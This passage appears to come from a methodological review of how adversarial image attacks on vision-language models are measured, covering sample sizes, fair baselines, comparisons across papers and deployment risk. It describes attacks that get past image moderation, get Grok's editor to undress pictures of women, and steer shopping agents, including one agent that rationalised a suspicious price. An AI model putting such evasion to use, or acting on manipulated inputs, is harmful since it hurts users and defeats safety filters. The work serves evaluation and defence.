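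A more likely explanation is something that affected many images at once, such as an update to the victim model or an unreported change in settings. Zhao and colleagues warn that providers update their models. When the researchers varied two other settings, the success rate on GPT-6 Luna moved between 58% and 80% without a consistent trend.

Variation this large makes some of the ablation results hard to interpret. The success rate on GPT-6 Luna fell from 58% to 44% without the component that averages over several crops of the image in each round. That 14-point drop is smaller than the gap between two runs of the complete attack. The evidence that the component helps is stronger when both victim models are considered, since the rate on GPT-6 Astra also fell, by 11 points.

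### What changed with 1,000 images

M-Attack-V2 succeeded less often on all five victim models with 1,000 images than with the 100 in the main test. On GPT-6 Luna, 76 successes in 100 give an interval of 67–83%, which excludes the 61% from the larger test. Other attacks also succeeded less often. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, M-Attack's success rate fell from 88% to 72% and FOA-Attack's from 92% to 78%. The original 100 pairs may have been easier than average, but Zhao and colleagues also regenerated many of the altered images, which may also have contributed to the drop.

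In the larger test, M-Attack-V2 still had the highest success rate on all five victims, and it led the best rival by 17 to 29 points on the GPT-6 models. But its lead over M-Attack on GPT-6 Luna shrank from 52 points to 29, so the smaller test's estimate of that improvement was much too high.

M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o also fell, from 95% to 86.8%, in the 1,000-image test by Li and colleagues. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, M-Attack led AnyAttack 26% to 23% on 100 images at the usual step size but was slightly behind on 1,000. Neither lead is large enough to show which attack is better.

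### Mixed sample sizes in O-Attack

Nie and colleagues state that they used 1,000 source images, and the success rates in their main results have decimals, which is consistent with that number. But all 60 rates for individual victims at 8/255 and 12/255 are whole percentages, as are the rates in most of the ablations. With 1,000 images, only about one rate in ten would be a whole percentage. These tests almost certainly used 100 images, although the paper doesn't state a separate sample size for them.

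Several comparisons therefore set a result from about 100 images against the full attack's 81.4%, which comes from 1,000. All these figures are averages over six victims:

| Version of O-Attack, probably tested on 100 images | Success rate | Difference from 81.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 12/255 instead of 16/255 | 67.3% | −14.1 points |
| No random changes to the surrogates | 71.2% | −10.2 points |
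| Best alternative schedule for those changes | 75.8% | −5.6 points |
| Eight crops per round instead of ten | 77.3% | −4.1 points |
| A fourth surrogate | 82.2% | +0.8 points |

The 95% margin on each of the smaller tests is roughly 4 to 8 points, depending on how often the same images fool several victims. The last three differences could therefore be due to chance. The 10-point drop from removing the random changes to the surrogates is more convincing, but its exact size is uncertain.

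The comparison could also be biased. If the 100 images happened to be harder than average, every simplified version of the attack would look worse than the full one. The result with four surrogates is somewhat reassuring, because it is close to the full attack's rate despite the smaller sample. Reporting the full attack's rate on the same 100 images and using a paired test would fix the problem.

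A test of reasoning effort has a similar problem. O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high effort, and Nie and colleagues conclude that reasoning can amplify the attack. If they used 100 images, and eight changed to success while two changed to failure, χ² would be 3.6, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The result is stronger evidence for their other conclusion, that reasoning is not a reliable defence, than for an increase in risk.

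None of this undermines O-Attack's main results, where every attack was tested on 1,000 images. On GPT-5.4, it scored 77.2% and the best competing attack scored 46.5%, a gap far larger than chance would explain. On seven of the 24 victim models, however, its lead is too small to be clear without a paired test. On GLM-4.6V, for example, it scored 84.7% and M-Attack-V2 scored 83.0%.

### Why 24 victims are not 24 samples

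O-Attack came first on all 24 victims, but this is weaker evidence than 24 independent wins would be. All the victims received the same altered images, so a set that happened to suit O-Attack would have helped it on every victim. Some victims are also related, such as the two Qwen models.

If V victims have the same true success rate p, and ρ is the average correlation between their results on the same image, the standard error of their average is:

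√( p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (V − 1)ρ)/V )

Suppose the true average success rate is 80%, and the attack is tested with 1,000 images on 24 victim models. The 95% margin of error is ±0.5 points if the victims' results on the same image are independent, ±1.4 points if the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.3, and ±2.5 points if every image fools either all the victims or none. At ρ = 0.3, the 24 victims provide about as much information as three independent ones.

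An evaluator can avoid estimating ρ by using a bootstrap. The evaluator draws images at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, recalculates the average, and repeats both steps a few thousand times. Each image must keep its results for all the victims. If several source images share a target, the evaluator should draw targets instead and keep each target's images together.

Testing more images can't remove the uncertainty about an attack's success rate on untested models. O-Attack's success rates ranged from 49.2% to 95.5% across the tested models, so its average is a poor predictor of how often it would succeed against a new one.

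### Picking the best of many settings

As with surrogate sets, the highest success rate among many settings is partly luck. This table shows how far it would exceed the true rate, on average, if every setting had a true success rate of 60% and a separate sample of images:

| Settings tried | 100 images each | 1,000 images each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 8 points | 2.4 points |
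| 20 | 9 points | 2.9 points |

Testing all the settings on the same images reduces the excess, because easy images raise every rate together. It doesn't remove it.

Selecting the best-performing step size may have inflated M-Attack-V2's initial success rates. Zhao and colleagues chose 1.275, which had the highest success rates on Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both 100%. At the same step size, the rates were 98% and 95% in the main test, and 97% and 88% with 1,000 images. Harder images probably explain part of the drop between the main test and the 1,000-image test, but some decline is expected after this kind of selection.

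The solution is to choose settings on one set of images, measure the final rate on another, and keep the victim models used during development separate from those used in the final test.

### How well the competition photos represent other images

Even a narrow interval applies only to images like those in the test. The examples that Nie and colleagues show from the 2017 competition set include a butterfly, a camera, an ostrich and a motorboat. A success rate measured on photos like these may not hold for screenshots, receipts or security footage.

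Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 on two very different kinds of source image, with the same targets, budget and attack settings:

| Source images | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition photos | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| Overhead photos (PatternNet) | 93% | 73% | 97% |
| Chest X-rays (ChestMNIST) | 97% | 83% | 95% |

The attack doesn't depend on everyday photos. On Claude 3.7 it did better with X-rays, perhaps because they contain less detail to interfere with the target. ChestMNIST's standard images are only 28 × 28 pixels and become little more than a grey blur when enlarged, so full-size medical scans might give different results.

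Other attacks were more sensitive to the source images. Against Claude 3.7, M-Attack succeeded 48% of the time with overhead photos but only 31% with X-rays. Li and colleagues found that AnyAttack succeeded against GPT-4o 42% of the time with competition photos. It succeeded only 5% of the time with each of the new collections, though differences between the two papers' procedures could explain some of the drop.

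The test changed only the source images, so it provides no evidence about unusual targets, such as a particular document. It also used none of the GPT-6 models, which are harder to attack. An evaluator with a specific use should draw a second sample from the images that the system will receive and report the success rate on that sample separately.

### Choosing the number of images

The evaluator should first identify the smallest difference that would change a decision. A company choosing between two vision models might ignore a gap of 3 points but not one of 10. Estimating a single success rate near 50% with a margin of error of ±10 points takes about 100 images, ±5 takes about 400, and ±3 takes about 1,100.

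For two attacks on the same images, the number also depends on D, the share of images that are discordant. If d is the smallest difference that matters, the evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level with about:

N = ( 1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²) )² / d²

| Smallest difference that matters | D = 25% | D = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 47 images | 77 images |
| 10 points | 194 images | 312 images |
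| 5 points | 783 images | 1,254 images |
| 3 points | 2,178 images | 3,487 images |

By this formula, a test on 100 pairs can reliably detect differences of about 14 to 18 points. That is enough to distinguish M-Attack-V2 from AttackVLM, but not to rank most of the recent attacks.

A pilot on development images can be used to estimate D. The evaluator should also repeat the attack, the queries and the scoring during the pilot, since a larger sample won't correct for week-to-week changes in the victim model's behaviour. To keep such changes from favouring one attack, the evaluator should submit both attacks' images in the same period and in random order.

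The evaluator should then add a few images to allow for missing responses and set N before the test starts. Stopping as soon as one attack has a higher success rate would make a chance difference look real.

The evaluator also needs to choose the main comparison in advance. Comparing O-Attack with six rivals on 24 victims involves 144 tests, and about seven would pass the 5% threshold by chance if there were no real differences. The evaluator can treat the other comparisons as exploratory or apply a stricter threshold to them.

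The report should give the number of images, the number of successes, the Wilson interval and the query dates with each success rate. It should also give the two discordant counts for each pair of attacks. Publishing the result for every image would let other researchers run paired tests against later attacks.

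## Comparing attacks within and across papers

With enough images, an evaluator can rule out luck as the reason one attack scored higher than another, but unequal conditions are harder to rule out. The higher-scoring attack may have had more surrogates or computing time, and the lower-scoring one may not have run as its developers intended.

### What to hold equal

Within one paper, the evaluator controls all of these conditions:

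| Condition | What to hold equal |
|---|---|
| Surrogates | The same model files for every attack |
| Perturbation budget | The same limit, checked on the saved images |
| Optimisation steps | Enough rounds for every attack to level off |
| Computing time | The same number of passes through the surrogates, or results at several time limits |
| Tuning effort | The same number of settings tried, on the same development victims |
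| Images | The same source-target pairs, saved in the same file format |
| Scoring | The same victim version, prompt, judge and threshold |

These conditions can conflict. Two attacks may both run for 300 rounds, but one that averages over ten crops of the image in each round uses far more computing time. Giving every attack identical settings can also be unfair, because a step size that suits one attack may work badly for another. It is usually better to tune each attack separately, with the same number of trials, and to report how success grows with computing time.

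### Newer attacks that lose to older ones

In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023; not the Li group that developed M-Attack) built the TA-Bench benchmark to compare more than 30 attacks on 25 image classifiers. They used 5,000 photos that every victim classifier had labelled correctly and measured the classifiers' accuracy after the attack, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

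In each round, three of the published attacks, VT, IR and TAIG, calculate how to change the pixels for several randomly altered copies of the image, then average the results. VT makes 20 of these calculations per round. Li, Guo and colleagues gave simple baselines the same kinds of random alteration and the same number of calculations, but left out each attack's own innovation. The baselines beat all three attacks, so most of the published gains probably came from the averaging, which any attack could use.

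They also tested whether other methods still helped when the underlying optimiser was stronger. The stronger optimiser combined momentum with four kinds of random alteration. These are the victims' average accuracies over ten choices of surrogate:

| Method added to the optimiser | Basic optimiser | Stronger optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 42.4% |
| ILA++ | 79.9% | 41.5% |
| FIA | 80.1% | 54.1% |
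| NAA | 72.7% | 42.6% |

NAA lowered accuracy by 19 points with the basic optimiser. With the stronger optimiser, NAA made no difference and FIA made the attack less effective. The ranking also depended on the surrogate. With the basic optimiser, FIA beat NAA when the surrogate was ResNet-50 or VGG-19 and lost with the other eight surrogates.

TA-Bench predates today's multimodal models, so its rankings are mainly of historical interest. The equal-computation test is still useful because M-Attack-V2 and O-Attack also average over several crops.

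In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues found the same problem in newer work. They ran each attack with the same budget and number of rounds, and several later attacks did worse than VMI-FGSM, which combines VT with momentum. VMI-FGSM had an average success rate of 52.7%, compared with 36.3% for the later AI-FGTM. This comparison is also unequal, because AI-FGTM makes only one calculation per round and VMI-FGSM makes more. But MI-FGSM, which also makes only one, still did slightly better than AI-FGTM, at 38.3%.

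The review's results for attacks on several surrogates at once are similar. Simply averaging the surrogates' outputs, an idea from 2016, scored 66.8% and beat five of seven later methods. But one of the five, Ghost, fooled VGG-16 only 77% of the time, while plain averaging always fooled it. Every attack in this test was supposed to use VGG-16 as a surrogate, but Ghost's low rate suggests that Ghost didn't.

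Wang and colleagues recommend comparing attacks mainly with others of the same type, since attacks of different types can often be combined. They also recommend using the latest, more robust versions of standard classifiers, saving altered images as ordinary image files before testing them, and reporting how much computation each attack requires.

### Unequal sets of surrogates

The attacks that Nie and colleagues compared had between one and five surrogates. The rates below are averages over six commercial models:

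| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | One CLIP encoder | 0.7% |
| AnyAttack | One CLIP encoder and two other encoders | 2.1% |
| M-Attack | Three CLIP encoders | 39.7% |
| FOA-Attack | Three CLIP encoders | 46.2% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Four CLIP encoders | 69.2% |
| MPCAttack | Three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B | 69.7% |
| O-Attack | Three CLIP encoders | 81.4% |

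O-Attack, M-Attack and FOA-Attack used the same three encoders as surrogates, so the choice of surrogates can't explain O-Attack's lead over the other two. O-Attack also beat M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack with fewer surrogates. When it used the same four encoders as M-Attack-V2, it led by 13 points, though probably on only 100 images.

The number of surrogates still matters a great deal. O-Attack's success rate fell 21 points, to 60.0%, when it used one surrogate instead of three. That drop is larger than O-Attack's lead over either M-Attack-V2 or MPCAttack. If the two versions had appeared under different names, the three-surrogate version would have looked like a major improvement in method.

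Unequal surrogates can also hide an attack's advantage. Zhao and colleagues first compared M-Attack-V2 with MPCAttack using each attack's own surrogates, then gave M-Attack-V2 the same five as MPCAttack:

| Victim | MPCAttack | M-Attack-V2, own four surrogates | M-Attack-V2, MPCAttack's five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48% | 60% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38% | 61% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 49% | 76% | 81% |
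| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 95% | 99% |

On GPT-6 Astra, M-Attack-V2's lead grew from 12 points to 26 when the attacks used the same surrogates. The last three victims are so easy to fool that results on them don't separate the attacks. A paper that tested only those three victims and ran each attack with its own surrogates would have ranked MPCAttack first.

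M-Attack-V2 also has one more surrogate than the original M-Attack. In an ablation on GPT-6 Astra, the full M-Attack-V2 succeeded 68% of the time, and 49% without its two main techniques, averaging over crops and using auxiliary target images. M-Attack succeeded 40% of the time on the same model. The new surrogate set, the momentum and the larger step size together therefore account for perhaps 9 of the 28 points of improvement. That split is only approximate, because the test used 100 images.

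### Unequal computing time and tuning

Zhao and colleagues report that M-Attack-V2 takes 24 seconds per image, only 9.4% longer than M-Attack. However, they timed a version with two crops per round, while their main results use ten. For K crops and P auxiliary images, their cost estimates imply that each round needs this much computation relative to M-Attack with the same surrogates:

relative cost = K(3 + P) / 3

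With two auxiliary images, the relative amount of computation is 3.3 for two crops and 16.7 for ten. Running time grows more slowly because a graphics card can process crops in parallel. Nie and colleagues measured about 283 seconds per image for the ten-crop version on the same type of card.

In another of the paper's comparisons, M-Attack-V2 did better after 100 rounds than M-Attack did after 500, but by the formula it used about 3.3 times as much computation. Computation doesn't explain all of its advantage, since it scored 57% on GPT-6 Astra with the crop averaging removed. The comparison also needs a test of M-Attack with ten crops per round, which the paper lacks.

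O-Attack's lead over MPCAttack also depends on computing time. The full version of O-Attack takes about 245 seconds per image and leads by 12 points. A version with three crops takes 86 seconds, close to MPCAttack's 79, and leads by only 2 points (71.7% against 69.7%). O-Attack has a clearer advantage over M-Attack-V2, reaching 75.2% in about half the time that M-Attack-V2 took to reach 69.2%.

Researchers often tune their own attack and run its rivals with default settings. In their main test, Zhao and colleagues used a step size of 1.275 for M-Attack-V2 and 1.0 for M-Attack on most victims. M-Attack-V2 led by 52 percentage points on GPT-6 Luna in that test, but by 33 points (72% against 39%) in a separate test with both attacks at 1.275. Some of this difference may be chance, because M-Attack's success rate on Luna varied between 21% and 41% over four step sizes with no steady trend. On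 the other four victims in the separate test, raising M-Attack's step size from 1.0 to 1.275 changed its success rate by at most three points.

### How a baseline can be weakened by accident

A rival attack can also score badly because part of it is unavailable. SGHA-Attack uses anchor images, which are reference pictures generated with Stable Diffusion. Its developers did not release them, so Zhao and colleagues used the official fallback, which takes the target image as the anchor. SGHA-Attack then succeeded only 1–4% of the time on six commercial models, about as often as the much older AttackVLM.

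These figures fairly measure the fallback version, but not necessarily SGHA-Attack as its developers ran it. Extra reference images seem to help a related attack. With crop averaging removed, M-Attack-V2 scored 44% on GPT-6 Luna with its auxiliary images and 32% without them. However, Zhao and colleagues tried to give SGHA-Attack a reasonable chance by using three surrogates, where the official code uses one.

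File names can cause a larger error. The SSA-CWA code reads its input files in alphabetical order, so "10.png" comes before "2.png". Suppose there are 100 source images and 100 target images, each set named 0.png to 99.png, and the code processes the sources alphabetically while the scoring program lists the targets numerically. Only 12 of the 100 outputs would be compared with the right target. An attack that succeeded half the time would score about 6%, plus any accidental matches. Zhao and colleagues noticed the problem and scored each SSA-CWA image against the target it was made for.

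The file format may matter too. When Zhao and colleagues compressed images as JPEGs at quality 75, AnyAttack succeeded on GPT-4o only 5% of the time, compared with 42% in the original M-Attack paper. M-Attack's success rates were much closer, at 91% with compression and 95% in the original paper. The two papers made their AnyAttack images separately, so compression may not be the whole explanation. But saving every image as a JPEG could weaken one attack much more than another.

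The best safeguard is to reproduce a published result before testing a baseline on anything new, using the same victim, image pairs and scoring as the original paper. If the success rate is far below the published one, the evaluator should look for the cause or ask the developers for their images. When the original victim is no longer available, a high success rate on a similar model is weaker but useful evidence that the baseline works. For example, Zhao and colleagues measured a 98% success rate for M-Attack on GPT-5, so their copy of the attack almost certainly works.

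### The same two attacks in three papers

Comparisons across papers are harder because nobody held the conditions equal. AnyAttack and M-Attack both appear in the original M-Attack paper, in the O-Attack paper by Nie and colleagues and in the M-Attack-V2 paper by Zhao and colleagues. All three groups used a budget of 16/255 and source photos from the 2017 competition set, but much else differed:

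| | M-Attack paper | O-Attack paper | M-Attack-V2 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Astra |
| AnyAttack | 42% | 2.3% | 28% |
| M-Attack | 95% | 29.1% | 40% |
| Score needed for success | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.3 |
| Judge | An older model | Not named | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Image pairs | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Targets | Images with hand-written keywords | Random MSCOCO photos | Images with hand-written keywords |
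| Altered images | Made by the M-Attack group | Made by the O-Attack group | Made by the M-Attack-V2 group |

GPT-6 Astra also ran with low reasoning effort, a setting that GPT-4o doesn't have.

The threshold alone is reason to doubt that OpenAI made GPT-5.4 very robust and then lost some of that robustness in GPT-6 Astra. In the M-Attack paper's test with 1,000 images, the stricter threshold lowered AnyAttack's success rate on GPT-4o by 34 points. That is most of the 40-point gap between its rate at the looser threshold and its 2.3% on GPT-5.4. M-Attack's rate fell by 25 points, less than half of its 58-point gap.

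If the threshold mattered as much on GPT-5.4 as on GPT-4o, M-Attack would have scored about 41% on GPT-5.4 at a threshold of 0.3, and AnyAttack about 12%. On GPT-6 Astra, in the test with 1,000 images, M-Attack scored 28% and AnyAttack 22%. By this rough correction, GPT-6 Astra would be harder to fool than GPT-5.4 with M-Attack but easier with AnyAttack. That is possible, but a difference in how the groups ran AnyAttack is at least as likely an explanation.

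Results on the open model InternVL 3.5 point the same way. In the O-Attack paper, AnyAttack succeeded on it 4.1% of the time, with an average judge score of 0.088. Scores can't be negative, so the average limits how many responses could have passed the looser threshold:

share above 0.3 ≤ 0.088 / 0.3 = 29%

The true share was probably much lower, because it could reach 29% only if every other response scored zero. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of the 8-billion-parameter InternVL 3.5, 66% of responses to AnyAttack matched at least a quarter of the target's keywords, compared with 13% for AttackVLM. On Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, where AnyAttack's keyword rates were similar, the judge accepted 49% and 34% of the responses.

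Neither the victim model nor the threshold seems to explain a gap this large, although the two groups may have used different sizes of InternVL 3.5. AnyAttack may do worse with MSCOCO targets, or the O-Attack group's AnyAttack images may have been weaker for some technical reason. O-Attack's lead over M-Attack doesn't depend on which explanation is right, but the 2.3% figure is poor evidence of what AnyAttack can do or how robust GPT-5.4 is.

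### A controlled re-run

To separate these causes, an evaluator could collect the stored images from all three groups and submit them to the same victims: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra and InternVL 3.5. The open model is useful because its weights can't change between tests. Every victim should receive the same prompt in the same week, and one judge should score all the responses with one threshold. The evaluator can then change one condition at a time:

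| What changes | What stays the same | Cause it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Image files, prompt, judge and threshold | Differences between victims |
| Threshold | Judge scores | The definition of success |
| Judge | Saved responses | The judge's strictness |
| Group that ran the attack | Image pairs, victim and scoring | Differences in code, settings or file format |
| Target collection | Attack code, source photos, victim and scoring | Easier or harder targets |

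The first three rows need only the stored files. With 1,200 pairs from the three papers and two attacks, the four victims would produce 9,600 responses to altered images and 4,800 descriptions of the real targets. The last two rows require some new images, because each group's stored files combine its own targets with its own way of running the attack, so the evaluator would need to run each group's code on the other groups' pairs. Changing the judge or the threshold requires no further queries to the victims.

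The effect of a stricter threshold depends on the attack, so the evaluator should publish the success rate for every combination instead of assigning each cause a fixed number of points. If a provider has withdrawn one of the victims, the evaluator can still rescore any responses the original researchers saved. Rescoring would show how much the judge and threshold contributed to the difference, but not whether the rest came from the victim or the images.

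## From a measured rate to the risk for a deployed system

In most tests on commercial models, researchers sent an image and a short prompt directly to the model's API. A product built on the same model may shrink and compress the image, add instructions and other data, run filters, keep logs and send some cases to a person for review. An attack that fools the model 60% of the time could therefore cause harm in far fewer than 60% of attempts on the product.

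### What a product adds to a model

Each step between the upload and the final action can weaken an attack or fail to:

| Step | How it can stop an attack | Why it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing | Averages out fine changes | Broader changes survive |
| Compression | Removes some small changes | Strong attacks often survive it |
| System prompt and other data | A written price or title may contradict the picture | The prompt may ask for a single label, which leaves no room for a warning |
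| Filters | A second model may catch what the first one missed | It may have the same weakness |
| Logging and rate limits | The provider can block an account after repeated failures | An attack may work the first time |
| Human review | A person may notice the alteration or the odd result | Reviewers may see only the cases that a model flags |

The overall risk per attempt is a product of conditional probabilities:

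P(harm) = P(image reaches the model) × P(model is fooled, if the image reaches it) × P(no later check stops it, if the model is fooled) × P(harm follows, if nothing stops it)

The evaluator has to measure each factor on the images that got through the previous steps. Suppose two filters each miss half of all altered images. If their mistakes are unrelated, 25% of the images get past both, but if they miss the same images, 50% do.

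In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), two commercial services that detect sexual images both classified altered explicit images as neutral, with average confidence of 91.8% and 90.7%. Using both services together would not have caught these images. Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers would not have helped either, because both services gave the wrong classification with high confidence.

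### Early tests on commercial services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Mao, Fu and colleagues tested image-labelling services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They altered each of 200 photos under 180 combinations of surrogate and attack settings, which gave 36,000 images.

These services return several labels at once, each with a confidence score, and each service has its own vocabulary. The researchers therefore listed by hand which of a service's labels fitted each of their ten classes. They ignored labels below a confidence of 50% for Google and Amazon, and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu. The table shows how often the original class disappeared from the answer, and how often the surrogate's wrong class appeared in it:

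| Service | Original class missing | Surrogate's wrong class present |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Alibaba's service returned the wrong class more often than it omitted the right one. This can happen because a service, unlike a single-label classifier, can return both classes for the same image.

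The figures are averages over attacks with ResNet surrogates, so they estimate what an inexperienced attacker would achieve by picking settings at random. The first rate differed by about 13 points between the best and worst attack algorithms. Mao and colleagues discourage ranking the services by these results, which depend on their list of matching labels and their cut-offs.

A year later, *StyLess* (2023) reported much higher rates on Google's service: 75.6% for an existing attack and 85.2% with the paper's own addition. The attacks were probably stronger, but the criterion was also looser, since any change in the service's top label counted as a success. In an example from Mao and colleagues, Amazon's service labelled a baseball photo "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). An attack that only swapped the first two labels would succeed under the *StyLess* criterion,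 even though the service would still return "Baseball" to any product that checks for it.

### What preprocessing does to an attack

Zhao and colleagues tested two ways of cleaning an image before the model receives it. One was JPEG compression at quality 75. The other was DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and then has a diffusion model remove it, along with some of the attack. The setting t controls how much noise DiffPure adds. These are the success rates for M-Attack-V2:

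| Preprocessing | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| DiffPure, t = 25 | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| DiffPure, t = 75 | 7% | 6% | 8% |

Compression made a clear difference only on Gemini. A company that already compresses uploads to this quality should not expect much protection from it.

The stronger DiffPure setting nearly eliminated the attack. M-Attack-V2 still had the highest rates at this setting, but even AnyAttack, a much weaker attack, scored 6%, 3% and 7%, and some of these few successes may be scoring errors. The result probably makes DiffPure look better than it is. At t = 75 the process comes close to generating a new image, and the paper doesn't report how well the models then describe unaltered photos. The tests also don't cover an attacker who knows about the purification and designs images to survive it.

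*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* does report the cost of each defence. Its attack on a shopping agent built on Qwen-VL-Chat had nearly white-box access, so the success rates are high, but the trade-off is still informative:

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 96% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 72% | 94% |
| Slight blur | 68% | 92% |
| Encoder trained to resist attacks (Robust-CLIP) | 58% | 93% |
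| Separate check before the agent acts | 12% | 88% |
| Separate check and Robust-CLIP | 9% | 87% |

The separate check works best because it verifies the user's conditions, such as the price, without relying on how the agent interprets the picture. But it also raises the error rate on ordinary purchases from 4% to 12%. If all errors were equally harmful, the check would be worthwhile only if at least roughly one purchase in ten involved an altered image. A wrongly blocked order probably does less harm than a wrong purchase, so the check may be worthwhile even when attacks are much rarer.

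Logs could also help stop attacks. The researcher manually reviewed successful attacks and found that in 45% of them the agent acknowledged the high price in its written reasoning and then explained it away. In another 30% the agent ignored the price, and in 25% it matched the price to the wrong item. A program that compared the logged price with the user's request could have stopped the first group before payment.

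### Rates belong to a dated version

It is tempting to assume that newer models are harder to fool. For OpenAI's models that has been true of M-Attack-V2, but for Anthropic's the rate went up:

| Company | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 99% | GPT-6 Astra: 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7: 67% | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 97% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 95% |

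Zhao and colleagues changed judges between the two sets of models, but a stricter or more lenient judge would probably have moved all three companies' rates in the same direction. The share of responses with at least half the keywords also rose on Claude, from 32% to 88%, and fell on OpenAI's models, from 78% to 50%. In a single test, the original M-Attack also succeeded more often on Claude Sonnet 5.5 (85%) than on GPT-6 Astra (40%). A company that tested Claude 3.7 and then upgraded without retesting would have badly underestimated its risk.

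The model version needs an exact identifier, because a short name can cover several models. The "Gemini 3.1" that Nie and colleagues tested is a preview of the small Flash-Lite model. Their main results list Grok 4.3, but the only Grok model in their table of identifiers is grok-4.1-fast. They reached the commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, and they warn that a result for one version or access point doesn't measure another.

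An attack's success rate depends on the model's settings as well as its version. O-Attack's rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort, but this difference could be due to chance if the test used only 100 images.

Results on GPT-5 don't settle whether extra reasoning gives reliable protection. When reasoning effort was raised from low to high, M-Attack's success rate fell from 98% to 93% and M-Attack-V2's fell from 100% to 99%. M-Attack's drop would have a p-value of 0.06 even if the only images whose outcome changed were five that went from success to failure.

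### From a wrong caption to a harmful outcome

A false caption does harm only when a person or a program acts on it. If a photo app labels a harbour as a birthday party, the user may be mildly annoyed, but the same mistake in a system that approves insurance claims could cost money. An evaluator should identify the harmful event in the product and count that event directly.

**Moderation.** O-Attack also reduced the detection of unsafe images, and a missed unsafe image is closer to harm than a wrong caption. A platform would still need to know how many such images it publishes, how many people see them before removal, and how many unsafe images it would have missed without an attack. It should also check that the altered images still show the prohibited content.

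The comparison should include methods that need no surrogate model. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tests OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch with simple image transformations, and notes that earlier work rarely tested deployed image moderation this way. If an ordinary edit gets past a filter as often as a transfer attack does, blocking only the transfer attack will hardly reduce the risk.

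**Image editing.** *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* measures whether Grok's image editor accepts a request to remove someone's clothes, an outcome that is harmful in itself. The editor accepted every such request for AI-generated pictures of men and refused every one for unaltered pictures of women. The researchers then altered ten pictures of women to resemble each of ten pictures of men. The control results are clear enough that they can attribute any accepted request for these altered images to the alteration. But the 100 altered images come from only ten women and ten men, so an interval that treated them as independent would be too narrow.

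In another test from the same paper, a picture of Donald Trump altered to match Elon Musk led Google's reverse image search to return results about Musk. One example shows only that this can happen. To estimate the risk, an evaluator would need the share of searches that put a false match on the first page, the same figure for unaltered images, and some evidence that users believe or click on the match. Search results also change from day to day, so the evaluator should search with the altered and unaltered images at the same time.

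**Agents.** *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* counts how often an agent selects the wrong product, and a selection is nearly a purchase. On GPT-4o the attack succeeded in 41% of 200 scenarios, with a 95% interval of 34–48%, compared with 2% for unaltered images. But each scenario had only two products, the agent made a single choice, and the attacker knew the screen layout. A real agent might see the price again at the checkout. The paper notes that live shops may also have rate limits or other security measures that its simulation lacked.

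Visible tricks were about half as effective. On GPT-4o, a "Best Deal" label on the picture worked 19% of the time and a pop-up worked 22%. A seller who doesn't mind the manipulation being noticed could start with those.

For money, the final step is simple:

expected loss = attempts × increase in the success rate × loss per success

If 100 of a shop's 10,000 orders involve an altered picture, the attack raises the error rate on those orders by 39 percentage points, and each wrong purchase costs an extra $100, the expected loss is $3,900. The number of attempts is usually the least certain of these figures, and transfer tests cannot measure it.

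### Repeated attempts

A low success rate can still mean a high risk if the attacker can keep trying. With a success rate of p per independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At 5% per attempt, 20 attempts give 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Attempts with the same image are rarely independent, because some images work almost every time and others never do. If image i has its own success rate pᵢ, the correct figure is:

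average over images of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

All three of these invented cases have an average success rate of 5%:

| Success rates of individual images | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every image | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 41% for a tenth of the images, 1% for the rest | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| 100% for one image in 20, 0% for the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The simple formula gives an upper bound for repeated attempts with one image. It is more accurate when the attacker submits 20 different images, any of which would do, and the results are independent. An attacker who needs a particular photo to pass a filter can only use that photo, though they could alter it in several ways.

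To measure the risk directly, the evaluator can submit each image m times and count its successes, s. The estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts, for k up to m, is then:

1 − C(m − s, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. An image that succeeded twice in 20 attempts would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The evaluator averages this chance over all images, including those that never succeeded. New alterations of the same photo need a separate test, since they may succeed where the first version failed.

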